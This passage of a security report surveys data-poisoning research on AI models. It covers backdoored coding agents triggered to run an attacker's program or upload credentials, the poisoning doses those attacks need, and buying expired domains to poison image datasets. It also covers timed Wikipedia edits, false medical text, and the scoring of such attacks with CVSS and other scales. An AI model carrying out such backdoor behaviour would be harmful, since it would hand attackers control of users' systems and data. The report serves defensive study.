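A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a much more dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models with 600 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights on poisoned data, then used clean data to turn them into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The trigger was meant to make the agent download a program from the attacker's server and run it.

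The team used two triggers. One was a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could appear in that company's ordinary work. They gave each agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if at least one attempt contained the malicious command.

With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the 4-billion-weight agent succeeded on 92.7% of prompts with the file-path trigger and 10.5% with the rare string. On a single attempt, the averages were 50.9% and 1.8%. All three models were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the number of poisoned documents and their share of the data were the same for each. Success with the file path still rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. Repeat runs of the middle model varied from 24%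 to 84%, so the size of this increase is uncertain. With a different style of poisoned document, the largest model's success rate fell from 92.7% to 3.2%.

These documents averaged about 200 tokens, so a 0.1% share is roughly 500,000 documents. The researchers also made five runs with only 250, and the attack never worked. Those 250 documents held about 50,000 tokens, an eighth of the amount in the gibberish experiment, so the two tests are not quite equal. But even with 2,500 documents, which held slightly more poisoned text than Souly and colleagues used, the attack succeeded no more than 1.4% of the time.

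These results do not settle whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant for harmful actions. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, success was 0.6% in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest, each trained on an amount of text suited to its size. If the number needed were constant, these figures should have been similar, but each comes from a single run, and three runs of the same set-up elsewhere in the study ranged from 3.8% to 20%.

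*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test, using fine-tuning. The team taught a 4-billion-weight agent to upload the user's credentials once the system date reached a chosen year. Over 161 training runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and clean examples from 795 to 3,181, and counted the backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. It was never installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, whatever the amount of clean data, and was commonly installed from about 1,000. The poisoned share of the data did not predict the outcome. This supports the rule that the count matters, but only over a fourfold range of clean data, compared with the hundredfold range that Souly and colleagues covered.

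Near the threshold, chance had a large effect on the attack's success. Four training runs that differed only in their random starting point produced success rates between 23% and 99.7%. The training loss, the usual measure of how training is going, was almost the same in all four, so a developer watching it would have seen no warning.

The share of poisoned examples did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 successful backdoors activated on at most 2% of ordinary requests, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned examples were the majority. A dataset with a high proportion of poisoned examples is therefore more likely to produce a model that misbehaves in ordinary tests.

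| Triggered behaviour | Stage poisoned | Models | Poisoned examples and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless text (Souly and colleagues) | Pretraining | 600 million to 13 billion weights | 100 failed, 250 worked |
| Switching to German (Souly and colleagues) | Fine-tuning | GPT-3.5-turbo | 50 to 90 gave over 80% success |
| Uploading credentials (Pallakonda and colleagues) | Fine-tuning | 4 billion weights | None worked below 750; common from about 1,000 |
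| Running an attacker's program (Hu and colleagues) | Pretraining | 600 million to 4 billion weights | 250 gave 0%; 2,500 gave at most 1.4%; about 500,000 gave 10.5% or 92.7% in the largest model |

The number of poisoned documents needed has stayed nearly constant for simple behaviours and for one harmful behaviour in fine-tuning, but the figure of 250 has not carried over to harmful actions. Neither follow-up measured how much poison is needed in models larger than 4 billion weights, so it is still unknown, as it was in 2025, whether the number stays nearly constant for leading models.

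### What later training removes

Hu and colleagues' agents received later training that the gibberish models did not receive. They were trained first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation, or DPO), and finally by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. For the file-path trigger in the largest model, the success rate was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. Before any of this training, the average was 30.2%, because the raw model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. Testing only the raw model could therefore have seriously underestimated the danger.

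*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* earlier found that three behaviours survived training on example answers and DPO in models with 7 billion weights, again with 0.1% of the data poisoned. The models still produced gibberish, revealed their prompts, or claimed that California is larger than Texas. According to Souly and colleagues, a fourth backdoor in the same study, meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, mostly did not survive.

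*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found the opposite for a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. The backdoor worked more than 90% of the time with 2% of the examples poisoned, but later DPO on clean data deactivated it. Whether later training helps seems to depend on what the clean examples teach. Examples that show the right response to the requests the backdoor exploits can undo it, as safety training does for harmful requests. Training an agent to use a command line doesn't teach it that a rule about one file path is false.

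### What filtering would have to achieve

If an attacker needs a fixed number of documents, a filter raises the cost of the attack without ruling it out. For a filter that removes a fraction r of the poisoned documents, the attacker has to submit:

Documents needed = 250 ÷ (1 − r)

If a filter removes 90% of poisoned documents, an attacker has to plant 2,500 for 250 to get through, and if it removes 99%, the number rises to 25,000. This is an obstacle for an attacker who has to write each document by hand, but less of one for an attacker who can generate them automatically.

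Most text on the web never reaches a training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that 0.13% of poisoned web comments would get through collection and filtering. At that rate, getting 250 comments into a training set would take about 192,000 attempts, and the paper's own range is 100,000 to 1 million pages. The paper describes this as feasible with automated commenting and reports no sign that text-quality filters singled out the poisoned comments.

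Filters designed to detect poisoned data have had mixed results at best. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tried three detectors of unusual text on poisoned fine-tuning data. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples, and the best had an F1 score of 0.378 out of 1, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. The detectors performed poorly because the poisoned examples looked like ordinary questions and answers on the right topic. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) also reports that poisoning can survive filtering. The filters it tested ranged from removing examples at random to using a language model given a full description of the attack.

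Hu and colleagues think it is more practical to control what an agent does, for example by running it in an isolated environment and asking a person to approve risky commands. These controls work whatever the trigger is and however many poisoned documents got through.

### Attack complexity and impact

A large training set no longer justifies rating a backdoor's Attack Complexity as High in CVSS 3.1, since extra clean data hardly raises the number of poisoned examples needed. High is still the better choice for an outsider who plants text on the web, because they can't control whether the developer collects it, how it is filtered, or what training follows. Most of those obstacles disappear when a company downloads a small public dataset and fine-tunes a model on all of it, so Low is more accurate in that case. Choosing High would lower the Base score of the integrity-only flaw scored earlier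 from 7.5 to 5.9.

A team reviewing a suspicious dataset should record how many examples look wrong as well as their percentage. Sixty suspicious entries deserve about the same attention in a dataset of 100,000 as in one of 1,000. No count is safe in general, because the number of poisoned examples needed ranged from 20 to around 1,000 in these fine-tuning experiments alone.

We can learn very little about impact from the 250-document result. It comes from the gibberish experiment and doesn't show that 250 web pages can give an attacker control of a company's computers. The evidence for harm that severe comes from the agent experiment and involved about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues tested the file-path trigger in the largest agent with 250 documents, which never worked, and with the full 0.1%, which worked on more than nine prompts in ten, but they tested nothing in between. The number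 an attacker would need could lie anywhere in that gap.

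## Reaching a dataset and doing harm through it: web images and medical text

In the experiment with 250 poisoned documents, the researchers placed the documents in the training data themselves. An outsider would first have to get poisoned data into the dataset, and the harm would then depend on what people use the trained model for. One experiment measured how easily an outsider could poison a dataset of web images, and another measured the harm that poisoned medical text could cause.

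### Image datasets made of web addresses

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and anyone who wants to train on them downloads the images from the original websites. LAION-5B, for example, listed about five billion addresses, and the images would have filled several hundred terabytes. Storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage maintainers from distributing copies.

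The list of addresses stays the same after release, but the pictures at those addresses can change. Website owners rent their domain names, and when an owner stops paying, anybody can register the name and serve different pictures from the old addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured how much of ten datasets an attacker could control this way. They looked up every domain in May and August 2022, checked which of the expired ones were for sale, and calculated what an attacker could buy for $1,000, starting with the domains that cost least per image.

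| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Share that $1,000 buys | Images that $1,000 buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 232,000 |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% | 453,000 |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% | 254,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 747,000 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 204,000 |
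| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% | 14,400 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% | 4,400 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 600 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 |

The shares in the fifth column are minimums based on 2023 prices, and the last column is each share multiplied by the size of its dataset. Controlling 0.01% of any of the datasets cost no more than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, 0.01% is about 40,000 images.

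Older datasets have more expired domains, so ranking datasets by the share of images an attacker could poison puts FaceScrub first and LAION-2B-en last. If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, as it did for backdoors in text, the newer datasets are much more exposed, because the same $1,000 buys control of hundreds of thousands of their images.

Carlini and colleagues tested whether controlling only the images was enough to do harm. They replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on the result. They left the captions alone, since an attacker who buys a domain can't change those, and picked images whose existing captions suited the attack. The model misclassified a chosen picture in 60% of attempts. In a second test, they made the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion flag a chosen picture as sexual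 or otherwise unsuitable in more than 90% of attempts.

People were still downloading these datasets years after release. The researchers bought six expired domains per dataset, answered every request with a "not found" error and logged the visitors. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. MITRE bases its Demonstrated label for poisoned public datasets on this exercise.

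### Edits timed before a snapshot

Other datasets come from copies of a website that the site's operator makes at regular intervals. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but a false statement on the page when the operator copies it stays in that copy. The schedule is predictable, so an attacker could time false edits to be on the page at that moment. Carlini and colleagues estimated that this could work for 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. The median for the other languages they examined was 8.2%. They made no edits, and their estimate leaves out bans and limits on rapid editing, so a real attacker would reach fewer articles.

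Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in one modern training corpus, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. Multiplying the two figures gives 0.0044% of the corpus, which is still about 44,000 documents in a corpus of a billion.

Carlini and colleagues calculated that if Wikipedia held each copy for a day and applied its editors' corrections before release, it would remove 90% of malicious edits, compared with 50% for a five-minute wait. Wikimedia, the foundation that runs the site, acknowledged the problem.

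### What dataset owners changed

After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six of the ten datasets began to include a hash of every image: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three larger LAION sets. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests they had logged. When a user turns the option on, the program discards any image that has changed since the maintainer computed its hash.

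The hash check discards a lot of data. Of CC-3M's 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes. Most of the other 1.8 million had probably changed for innocent reasons, such as a website resizing its pictures. A team that uses the check therefore keeps only about a third of the original dataset, which gives it a strong incentive to leave the check off. A looser comparison that tolerates resizing would keep more images, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to pass it.

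A hash also protects an image only if the maintainer computes it when first collecting the image, because the domain hosting it can lapse before the dataset is released. The maintainers of COYO-700M spent nearly a year collecting its images, and some domains lapsed during that time. On the day the dataset came out, $1,000 would have bought enough of those domains to control 0.1% of its images. Three datasets that appeared after the researchers first published their findings, MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, had no hashes.

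The prices in the table are now historical. LAION's maintainers withdrew the original LAION-5B over child sexual abuse material and other unsafe content, and released a filtered subset. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that a large portion of the original images are no longer available. This is not enough to tell how many of the images' domains an attacker could buy, since a site can delete an image and keep its domain.

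Any list of web addresses that a team downloads without checking still has this weakness. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from the US programme on detecting backdoored models, describes poisoning of web-scale data as "theoretically feasible and increasingly practical". For text, attackers may not need to buy anything, because they can post comments on other people's websites.

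### False medical text in a training corpus

An attacker's access to a dataset is a poor guide to the harm they could do through it, because a misclassified photograph may be a nuisance while a wrong answer about a drug could injure a patient. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) put false medical articles into the Pile, a public collection of text for training language models, and measured how often models trained on it gave harmful answers.

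TechSpot reports that the team chose 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. It used GPT-3.5-turbo to write 50,000 false articles, averaging 600 tokens, for less than $100. The team judged that outsiders could add misinformation to seven of the Pile's 22 parts, including its web crawl and the question-and-answer site StackExchange. It counted Wikipedia as stable but acknowledged that a well-timed edit could still get through. Most of the Pile's medical text comes from PubMed, the US government's library of medical research, which is much harder for an outsider to alter.

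The researchers trained seven models with 1.3 billion weights on 31.4 billion tokens each. One model's training text was clean, and false articles made up 0.5% or 1% of all the training text for the other six. They also trained models with 4 billion weights on 104.7 billion tokens, with as little as 0.001% of the text poisoned, which is about a million tokens, or roughly 1,750 articles.

At the higher doses, the models gave more harmful answers on the targeted topics and on medical subjects that the false articles did not cover. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reports that harmful answers rose by 4.8% at a dose of 0.001%. This probably means 4.8 percentage points, or about one extra harmful answer in every 21 answers, because reviewers read only hundreds of passages by hand. That is too few to detect a relative change of 4.8% in something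 that happens only a few times in a hundred.

The well-known result at the lowest dose rests on limited evidence. Carew, a physician who reviewed the study, gives its p-value as 0.038, so chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in 26. Carew also notes that the team used only one training dataset. The evidence of harm at 0.5% and 1% is stronger, but those doses require far more false text.

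TechSpot quotes the team's estimate that a similar attack on Llama 2, with 70 billion weights and 2 trillion training tokens, would take 40,000 articles. The estimate assumes that the attacker has to poison the same percentage of the training data. Unlike a backdoor with a rare trigger, false medical articles cover the same subjects as accurate ones, so extra clean text may well dilute their effect.

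### Why medical benchmarks missed it

The poisoned models scored about as well as the clean ones on five medical benchmarks. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) reports a similar result for GPT-4o, a far larger model, after fine-tuning on poisoned medical data.

In the benchmarks, a model chooses among fixed answers, whereas the reviewers judged text that the model wrote freely. Some of the benchmarks are also small. One of the five has 265 questions, so its scores have a margin of error of about six percentage points, which could easily hide a five-point fall. Models this small probably also guess at many exam questions, so they have little accuracy to lose. A hospital therefore learns almost nothing from a model's exam scores about whether somebody poisoned its training data.

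Alber and colleagues tried three inexpensive remedies. They prompted the model to follow evidence-based medicine, supplied it with relevant PubMed abstracts, and trained it further on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None significantly reduced the harmful answers. But the model had not been trained to follow instructions, so the first two remedies might work better on an ordinary chatbot.

### Checking answers against a medical database

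The team proposed checking what the model writes. GPT-4 breaks an answer into simple statements, such as "drug A may treat disease B", and a program looks for each one in a database of 416,302 medical relationships. If any statement has no match, the program flags the answer.

The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. Those figures look good partly because the test contained so many harmful passages. Together with the reported accuracy of 78.1%, they imply that about 71% of the passages were harmful and that the check wrongly flagged about 56% of the harmless ones. If only 7% of a model's answers were harmful, the formula used earlier for scanner alerts gives:

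100 × 0.07 × 0.919 / (0.07 × 0.919 + 0.93 × 0.56) = 11

Only about 11 in every 100 flagged answers would then be harmful. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the study's senior researcher works, describes the check as nearly instant and cheap to run. It could still be useful for a few high-risk questions where a doctor reviews every alert, but a busy service would get too many false alerts to handle.

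### How firm is the evidence of real poisoning?

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had already poisoned a dataset through expired domains. In CC-3M they found one domain that had changed hands and was serving different images, all advertisements. In LAION-400M they sampled a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found nothing malicious. About 183 million of that dataset's images had changed since its release, so a changed image is poor evidence of an attack. The search covered only these two datasets and ended in 2022.

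The best documented financial loss came in November 2024, when a user asked ChatGPT for a program to buy cryptocurrency on the trading site pump.fun. The program ChatGPT wrote sent the user's private wallet key to a fraudulent web address, and within 30 minutes a thief had emptied the wallet of about $2,500. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2025) reports that scammers had spread documentation for the fake service at that address across GitHub, Stack Exchange, Medium and other sites that developers trust.

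Chen and colleagues then tested whether this was an isolated case. They started from known scam pages, had a language model turn each page into an ordinary programming request, and gave the requests to four models without web search. On average, 4.24% of the resulting programs contained a malicious address. They then took 1,377 requests that had produced malicious code from all four models and tried them on seven newer models, which produced malicious code between 12.9% and 47.3% of the time. These figures don't estimate the rate in everyday use, because the researchers built the requests from scam pages and, for the second test, kept only the most effective ones.

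The scam addresses probably came from training data, because the tested models had no other access to the web. But Chen and colleagues inferred this from the models' output and did not find the pages in any training set. A model can also generate a plausible address that a scammer happens to own. It is also unclear whether the scammers meant to influence a model, since the same pages would deceive human programmers.

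A case from 2026 is weaker still. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* describes a Reddit community with 46,000 followers that publishes false stories for AI companies to collect. It once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that the US president had died of rabies. A search summary draws on pages the system has just retrieved, so the false story need not have entered any model's training. Deleting the page would fix the summary if the story was only retrieved, but it would not fix a model already trained on it. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* treats malicious instructions in retrieved pages as often a more pressing risk than data poisoning for tools that search documents or act as agents.

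| Case | Did false data enter training? | Recorded harm |
|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Probably, on MITRE's account | Abusive messages; Microsoft withdrew the chatbot |
| VirusTotal samples, 2020 | Probably, on MITRE's account | No measured effect on detectors |
| Cryptocurrency scam, 2024 | Likely, inferred from models' output | About $2,500 |
| Reddit group, 2026 | No evidence | A false search summary |

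Hostile data is circulating, and some of it has probably reached commercial models. None of these cases involves a hidden trigger or an attacker tampering with an organisation's private dataset. The users who targeted Tay set out to corrupt one company's system, but that system was learning from messages anyone could send. The cases justify treating open web data as contaminated by default, but they don't show how likely any particular dataset is to be contaminated.

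### Estimating severity for a dataset

A team can estimate the severity of a poisoned dataset from five facts. As in CVSS, some concern how easy an attack is and others how much damage it can do.

The first thing to assess is who can change the dataset. If it is distributed as a list of web addresses, the owner of any listed site can change part of it, and so can anyone who buys a listed domain after it lapses. A private dataset may have only a dozen editors, but an intruder could still reach it. MITRE lists poisoned training data as one way an intruder may keep a foothold, and changing the passwords would not remove the poisoned data.

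Fixed, hashed versions of a dataset make tampering harder to carry out and easier to trace. If the data can change between downloads, a team that inspects one copy and finds it clean can't assume the next copy is clean too.

The damage spreads further when more models depend on the dataset, including models trained on datasets derived from it. Carlini and colleagues found that few people download the billion-image sets whole, but smaller collections such as LAION-Aesthetics consist almost entirely of images from those sets.

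A ranking of these risks should usually give the most weight to what the models decide. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. The same number of bad examples would do far less damage in a model that only suggests photo captions.

The last fact is how long repair takes. Retraining may take an afternoon for a small fine-tuned model and months for one that must be pretrained from scratch.

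No study gives weights for these five facts, so adding or multiplying scores would give false precision. It is more sensible to set a level based on the decisions the models are used for, raise it if many models depend on the data or if retraining is very expensive, and then use access and hashing to judge how soon to look for tampering.

This section uses two invented organisations as examples. The first, a hospital, has 40,000 patient notes, with names removed, that its staff have labelled by urgency. Real clinical models are trained on similar records, and *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* gives GatorTron as an example. The second, a photo company, trains its search tools on Conceptual 12M.

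| | Hospital notes | Conceptual 12M |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change it | Twelve staff, or someone using their accounts | Thousands of website owners, and buyers of lapsed domains |
| Fixed and hashed? | Yes, every month | Hashes exist, but the company does not check them |
| Models that use it | One | Three |
| What they decide | Which patients a doctor sees first | Which photos appear in a search |
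| Repair | Retrain from last month's version in a day | Download again and retrain for several weeks |
| Possible damage | High | Low |
| Ease of tampering | Low | High |

If neither organisation has seen anything suspicious, the photo company has the more obvious task, which is to turn on the hash check before its next download, even though it will lose many harmless pictures. The hospital's data needs less immediate work, but someone should compare each monthly version with the previous one and ask about unexplained label changes.

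A sign of tampering reverses the order. If the hospital finds that someone used a former employee's account to change 60 urgency labels, it should stop using the model that day, return to the last version from before the changes, and retrain. Those labels are only 0.15% of the data, but they could make the model treat one group of patients as less urgent. If the photo company found that 14,000 of its images now came from domains with new owners, it could finish its current work before replacing them.

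That would change if the photo company used the same images to train a filter that decides which pictures children can see. The dataset would be no easier to tamper with than before, but a poisoned picture could do serious harm, so the company should stop relying on the filter until it has checked the images.

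## Scoring poisoning with existing scales: a study of 56 attacks

A team may have trouble justifying its own rating of a poisoned dataset to an auditor, so a standard severity scale is attractive. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, applied four such scales to 56 published attacks on language models, eight of which were poisoning or backdoor attacks. They concluded that the scales barely distinguish one attack from another and that language models need scales of their own. Their individual ratings suggest that much of the similarity in scores came from the raters rather than the scales.

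### The four scales

One of the four was CVSS, in version 3.1. Another was DREAD, which Microsoft developed and which asks for five ratings from 1 to 10:

- Damage: how much harm the attack can do
- Reproducibility: how easily an attacker can repeat it
- Exploitability: how easy it is to carry out
- Affected users: how many people it would reach
- Discoverability: how easily someone could find the weakness

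The DREAD score is the average of the five ratings. Scores of 7 and above are High, and scores from 4 up to 7 are Medium. Assessors have moved away from DREAD towards more structured methods, partly because they often disagree about the ratings.

OWASP designed its Risk Rating for web applications. It combines likelihood with impact, which CVSS Base scores do not. Likelihood is the average of two groups of ratings, one about the attackers (such as their skill and motivation) and one about the weakness (such as how easily defenders would detect an attack). Impact averages a technical group, covering confidentiality, integrity and availability, and a business group, covering money, reputation, legal compliance and privacy. The scores in the study work out as:

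Score = Likelihood × Impact ÷ 10

For example, TrojLLM, an attack that hides triggers in prompts, has a likelihood of 6.4 and an impact of 6.1, so its score is 3.9. A separate table gives the attack a verbal rating of Critical because its likelihood and impact are both high, although a reader used to CVSS would take 3.9 for a low score.

Mansour Bahar and Wazan used the version of the SSVC decision tree meant for suppliers, who have to develop a fix. The actions it can lead to, from least to most urgent, are Defer, Scheduled, Out-of-cycle and Immediate. A company that downloads models would do better with the version for deployers, which takes into account how exposed the company's own system is.

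### How three language models rated the attacks

Mansour Bahar and Wazan thought human experts might need months or years to rate 56 attacks on four scales. They used GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Perplexity AI instead, then averaged the three ratings for each factor and rounded the result. They also read the models' reasoning and challenged what looked like mistakes. For instance, GPT-4o first interpreted Discoverability as how well known an attack was, and lowered one rating from 8 to 5 after the researchers explained the term.

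Some of the researchers' other challenges to GPT-4o's ratings could have biased the results. When GPT-4o rated one group of attacks as harming only confidentiality, they asked a leading question about integrity, and it changed its answer. When it gave two attacks identical ratings, they asked for distinct ones, and it adjusted three numbers by one point each.

The study tested the method on nine old CVEs that already had official ratings. The models' combined CVSS values matched the official ones exactly for seven of the nine. For SSVC, only one of the nine matched on every question, although 27 of the 36 individual answers agreed. The CVSS result may overstate the models' accuracy, because the official scores could have been in their training data.

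To measure how well each factor separated the attacks, the researchers used the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) for numerical ratings. For categories, they used entropy:

H = −Σ p × log₂(p)

Here p is the share of attacks that received a particular value. Entropy is 0 if every attack has the same value and 1 if the attacks divide evenly between two values.

### What the scales made of poisoning

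The averages below come from the scores that Mansour Bahar and Wazan published for each attack.

| Type of attack | DREAD | CVSS | OWASP | SSVC: Immediate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak, with access to the model's weights | 6.8 | 7.7 | 2.8 | 6 of 8 |
| Jailbreak, without that access | 7.2 | 7.0 | 3.4 | 6 of 8 |
| Prompt injection | 7.1 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 7 of 8 |
| Evasion (small changes to an input that fool the model) | 7.0 | 6.9 | 2.8 | 7 of 8 |
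| Extraction of training data or prompts | 7.0 | 7.5 | 3.6 | 8 of 8 |
| Inferring what was in the training data | 6.8 | 8.2 | 3.7 | 6 of 8 |
| Poisoning and backdoors | 7.2 | 7.2 | 4.2 | 7 of 8 |

DREAD's averages are too close together to rank the attack types. SSVC doesn't help either, because it put 47 of the 56 attacks in its most urgent category. The OWASP Risk Rating ranked poisoning clearly first, while CVSS ranked it fourth, a full point below attacks that reveal what a model was trained on. A team's priorities would therefore depend on which scale it used.

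Many factors hardly varied. The CVSS attack vector was Network for 55 of the 56 attacks, and by the researchers' count 53 had reached the proof-of-concept stage in SSVC. All eight attacks in the poisoning group had the same CVSS values for user interaction, confidentiality, integrity and availability, so each of those metrics had an entropy of 0. But attack complexity, scope and privileges required varied considerably within the group, with entropies of 0.81, 0.95 and 1.00.

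The final CVSS scores for poisoning also varied, from 5.3 to 9.3, spanning three severity bands. Their coefficient of variation is 18%, compared with 9% for DREAD and 8% for OWASP. This fits poorly with the researchers' view that rigid categories like those in CVSS are especially bad at distinguishing between attacks. Across all 56 attacks, however, OWASP's scores vary more than CVSS's (19% against 14%).

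### Scales, raters or attacks?

The three models' separate CVSS scores for the poisoning group show how much they disagreed:

| Attack | GPT-4o | Llama | Perplexity | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojLLM: triggers hidden in prompts | 7.7 | 10.0 | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| Best-of-Venom: poisoned preference data | 7.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| CodeBreaker: coding model that suggests unsafe code | 8.1 | 10.0 | 7.5 | 8.5 |
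| Retrieval poisoning: malicious documents that a model looks up | 7.7 | 5.7 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Poisoned clinical models | 7.7 | 5.7 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| BackdoorLLM: a benchmark of backdoor attacks | 7.7 | 10.0 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| Composite backdoor: a trigger in several parts | 7.7 | 10.0 | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| TA²: changes to a model's internal activity | 7.7 | 10.0 | 5.9 | 7.5 |

For three of the eight attacks, the highest and lowest ratings differ by 4.1 points, slightly more than the gap between the highest and lowest combined scores in the group. Each model also reused its answers. Llama and Perplexity each gave only two different sets of CVSS values for the eight attacks, and GPT-4o gave the same set to six. Mansour Bahar and Wazan noticed this repetition elsewhere in the study and hoped averaging would correct for it.

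Averaging hid some of the disagreement between the models. For confidentiality, Llama's rating was High for all eight attacks and Perplexity's was None, but the average was Low every time. For Best-of-Venom, the combined values produce a score of 5.3, lower than any of the three models' own scores.

Perplexity's ratings of the same eight attacks were inconsistent, ranging from 7 to 9 out of 10 for loss of confidentiality on the OWASP scale.

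The choice of attacks may also have reduced the variation in scores. All 56 came from research prominent enough for the researchers to notice, so weak or failed attacks are missing. Some attacks in the poisoning group fit that label only loosely. Retrieval poisoning does not alter the training data, and the top score of 9.3 went to BackdoorLLM, a benchmark covering many attacks. The study also had no comparison group of ordinary code flaws and no independent measure of how dangerous each attack was. If eight attacks are about equally dangerous, a good scale should give them similar scores.

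GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 both date from 2024, and today's much more capable models might well rate more consistently. *VLAI* (2025) describes a small model that agreed with experts' eventual severity ratings about 85% of the time in live tests. It was trained on a large collection of software vulnerability descriptions and their scores, and no such collection exists for poisoning. *From Description to Score* (2025) tests general-purpose models given only a CVE's written description. A description of a poisoned dataset would rarely cover who trains on it or what they use the model for, so even an excellent rater would have to guess.

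The study gives one good example of a fault in CVSS itself. The poisoned clinical models had combined DREAD ratings of 9 for both damage and affected users, the highest in the group. Their CVSS score was only 5.9 because version 3.1 has no metric for injury to patients.

### One poisoned model, eight scores

The effect of an analyst's assumptions is easiest to see in a single case. Suppose an attacker has put poisoned examples into a public dataset, and a company has trained a model on it. The attacker works over the network and needs no account, the damage is to integrity only, and Scope is unchanged. Three CVSS 3.1 metrics are still open, which gives eight possible results:

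| Attack Complexity | User Interaction | Low integrity impact | High integrity impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Required | 3.1 Low | 5.3 Medium |
| High | None | 3.7 Low | 5.9 Medium |
| Low | Required | 4.3 Medium | 6.5 Medium |
| Low | None | 5.3 Medium | 7.5 High |

The 7.5 is the integrity-only maximum worked out earlier. The 3.1 comes from this sum:

6.42 × 0.22 + 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 1.412 + 1.620 = 3.032, which rounds up to 3.1

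An analyst could defend every choice in the table. Complexity can be High or Low depending on how the company collects and filters its data. User Interaction is Required if an engineer has to choose the dataset and start the training, but None if an automatic job downloads the latest version every night. The integrity impact is Low if the model gives a few wrong answers of little consequence, but High if nobody can trust the model any more or if the few wrong answers decide something serious.

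A difficult attack that ruins a model and an easy attack that does minor damage both score 5.3. The first might call for retraining and the second for a note in the backlog, but a team that sees only the score would treat them alike.

The range widens if the analyst questions the other assumptions, and the same poisoned examples could score 3.1 or 9.3. A model's answers often go to software that another authority controls, which is a reason to mark Scope as Changed. That raises the score from 7.5 to 8.6. If the model can also leak a little private information, the score reaches 9.3, the same as BackdoorLLM's.

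A ready-made score hides these choices but doesn't remove them. Fluid Attacks' *Data and model poisoning*, an entry in a security company's catalogue of weaknesses, gives a default CVSS 3.1 score for the whole category. It assumes that the attacker has already logged in, which would lower the 7.5 above to 6.5. It also assumes that repair will take 60 minutes, which may be enough to restrict access to a dataset but is seldom enough to retrain and test a model. The company does say the score may change with context.

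A published score for a poisoned dataset is therefore of little use without the value of each metric and a sentence explaining that value. When a team compares two datasets, it should make the same assumptions about both unless it has evidence that they differ. Otherwise the ranking may reflect which analyst scored which dataset.

### Suspicious add-ons with low scores

Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *SkillVetBench*, found a similar problem with CVSS 4.0. They studied skills, add-ons that give an AI agent new abilities through written instructions and sometimes code. A language model reads each skill's files without running them, chooses the CVSS values used in a standard calculation of the score, and decides whether the skill is benign, suspicious or malicious.

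On a test set of 78 malicious and 22 harmless skills, those in the supply-chain category had an average CVSS score of 2.30 (Low), even though the judge found them suspicious. Memory poisoning, where a skill writes to an agent's long-term memory to change its later behaviour, had the highest average of any category, at only 4.54. Hossain and colleagues argue that CVSS has no metric for how easily instructions can hijack an agent, or for how much more dangerous a skill becomes in combination with others. Their own score, which includes both, is about 5.1 for the supply-chain group.

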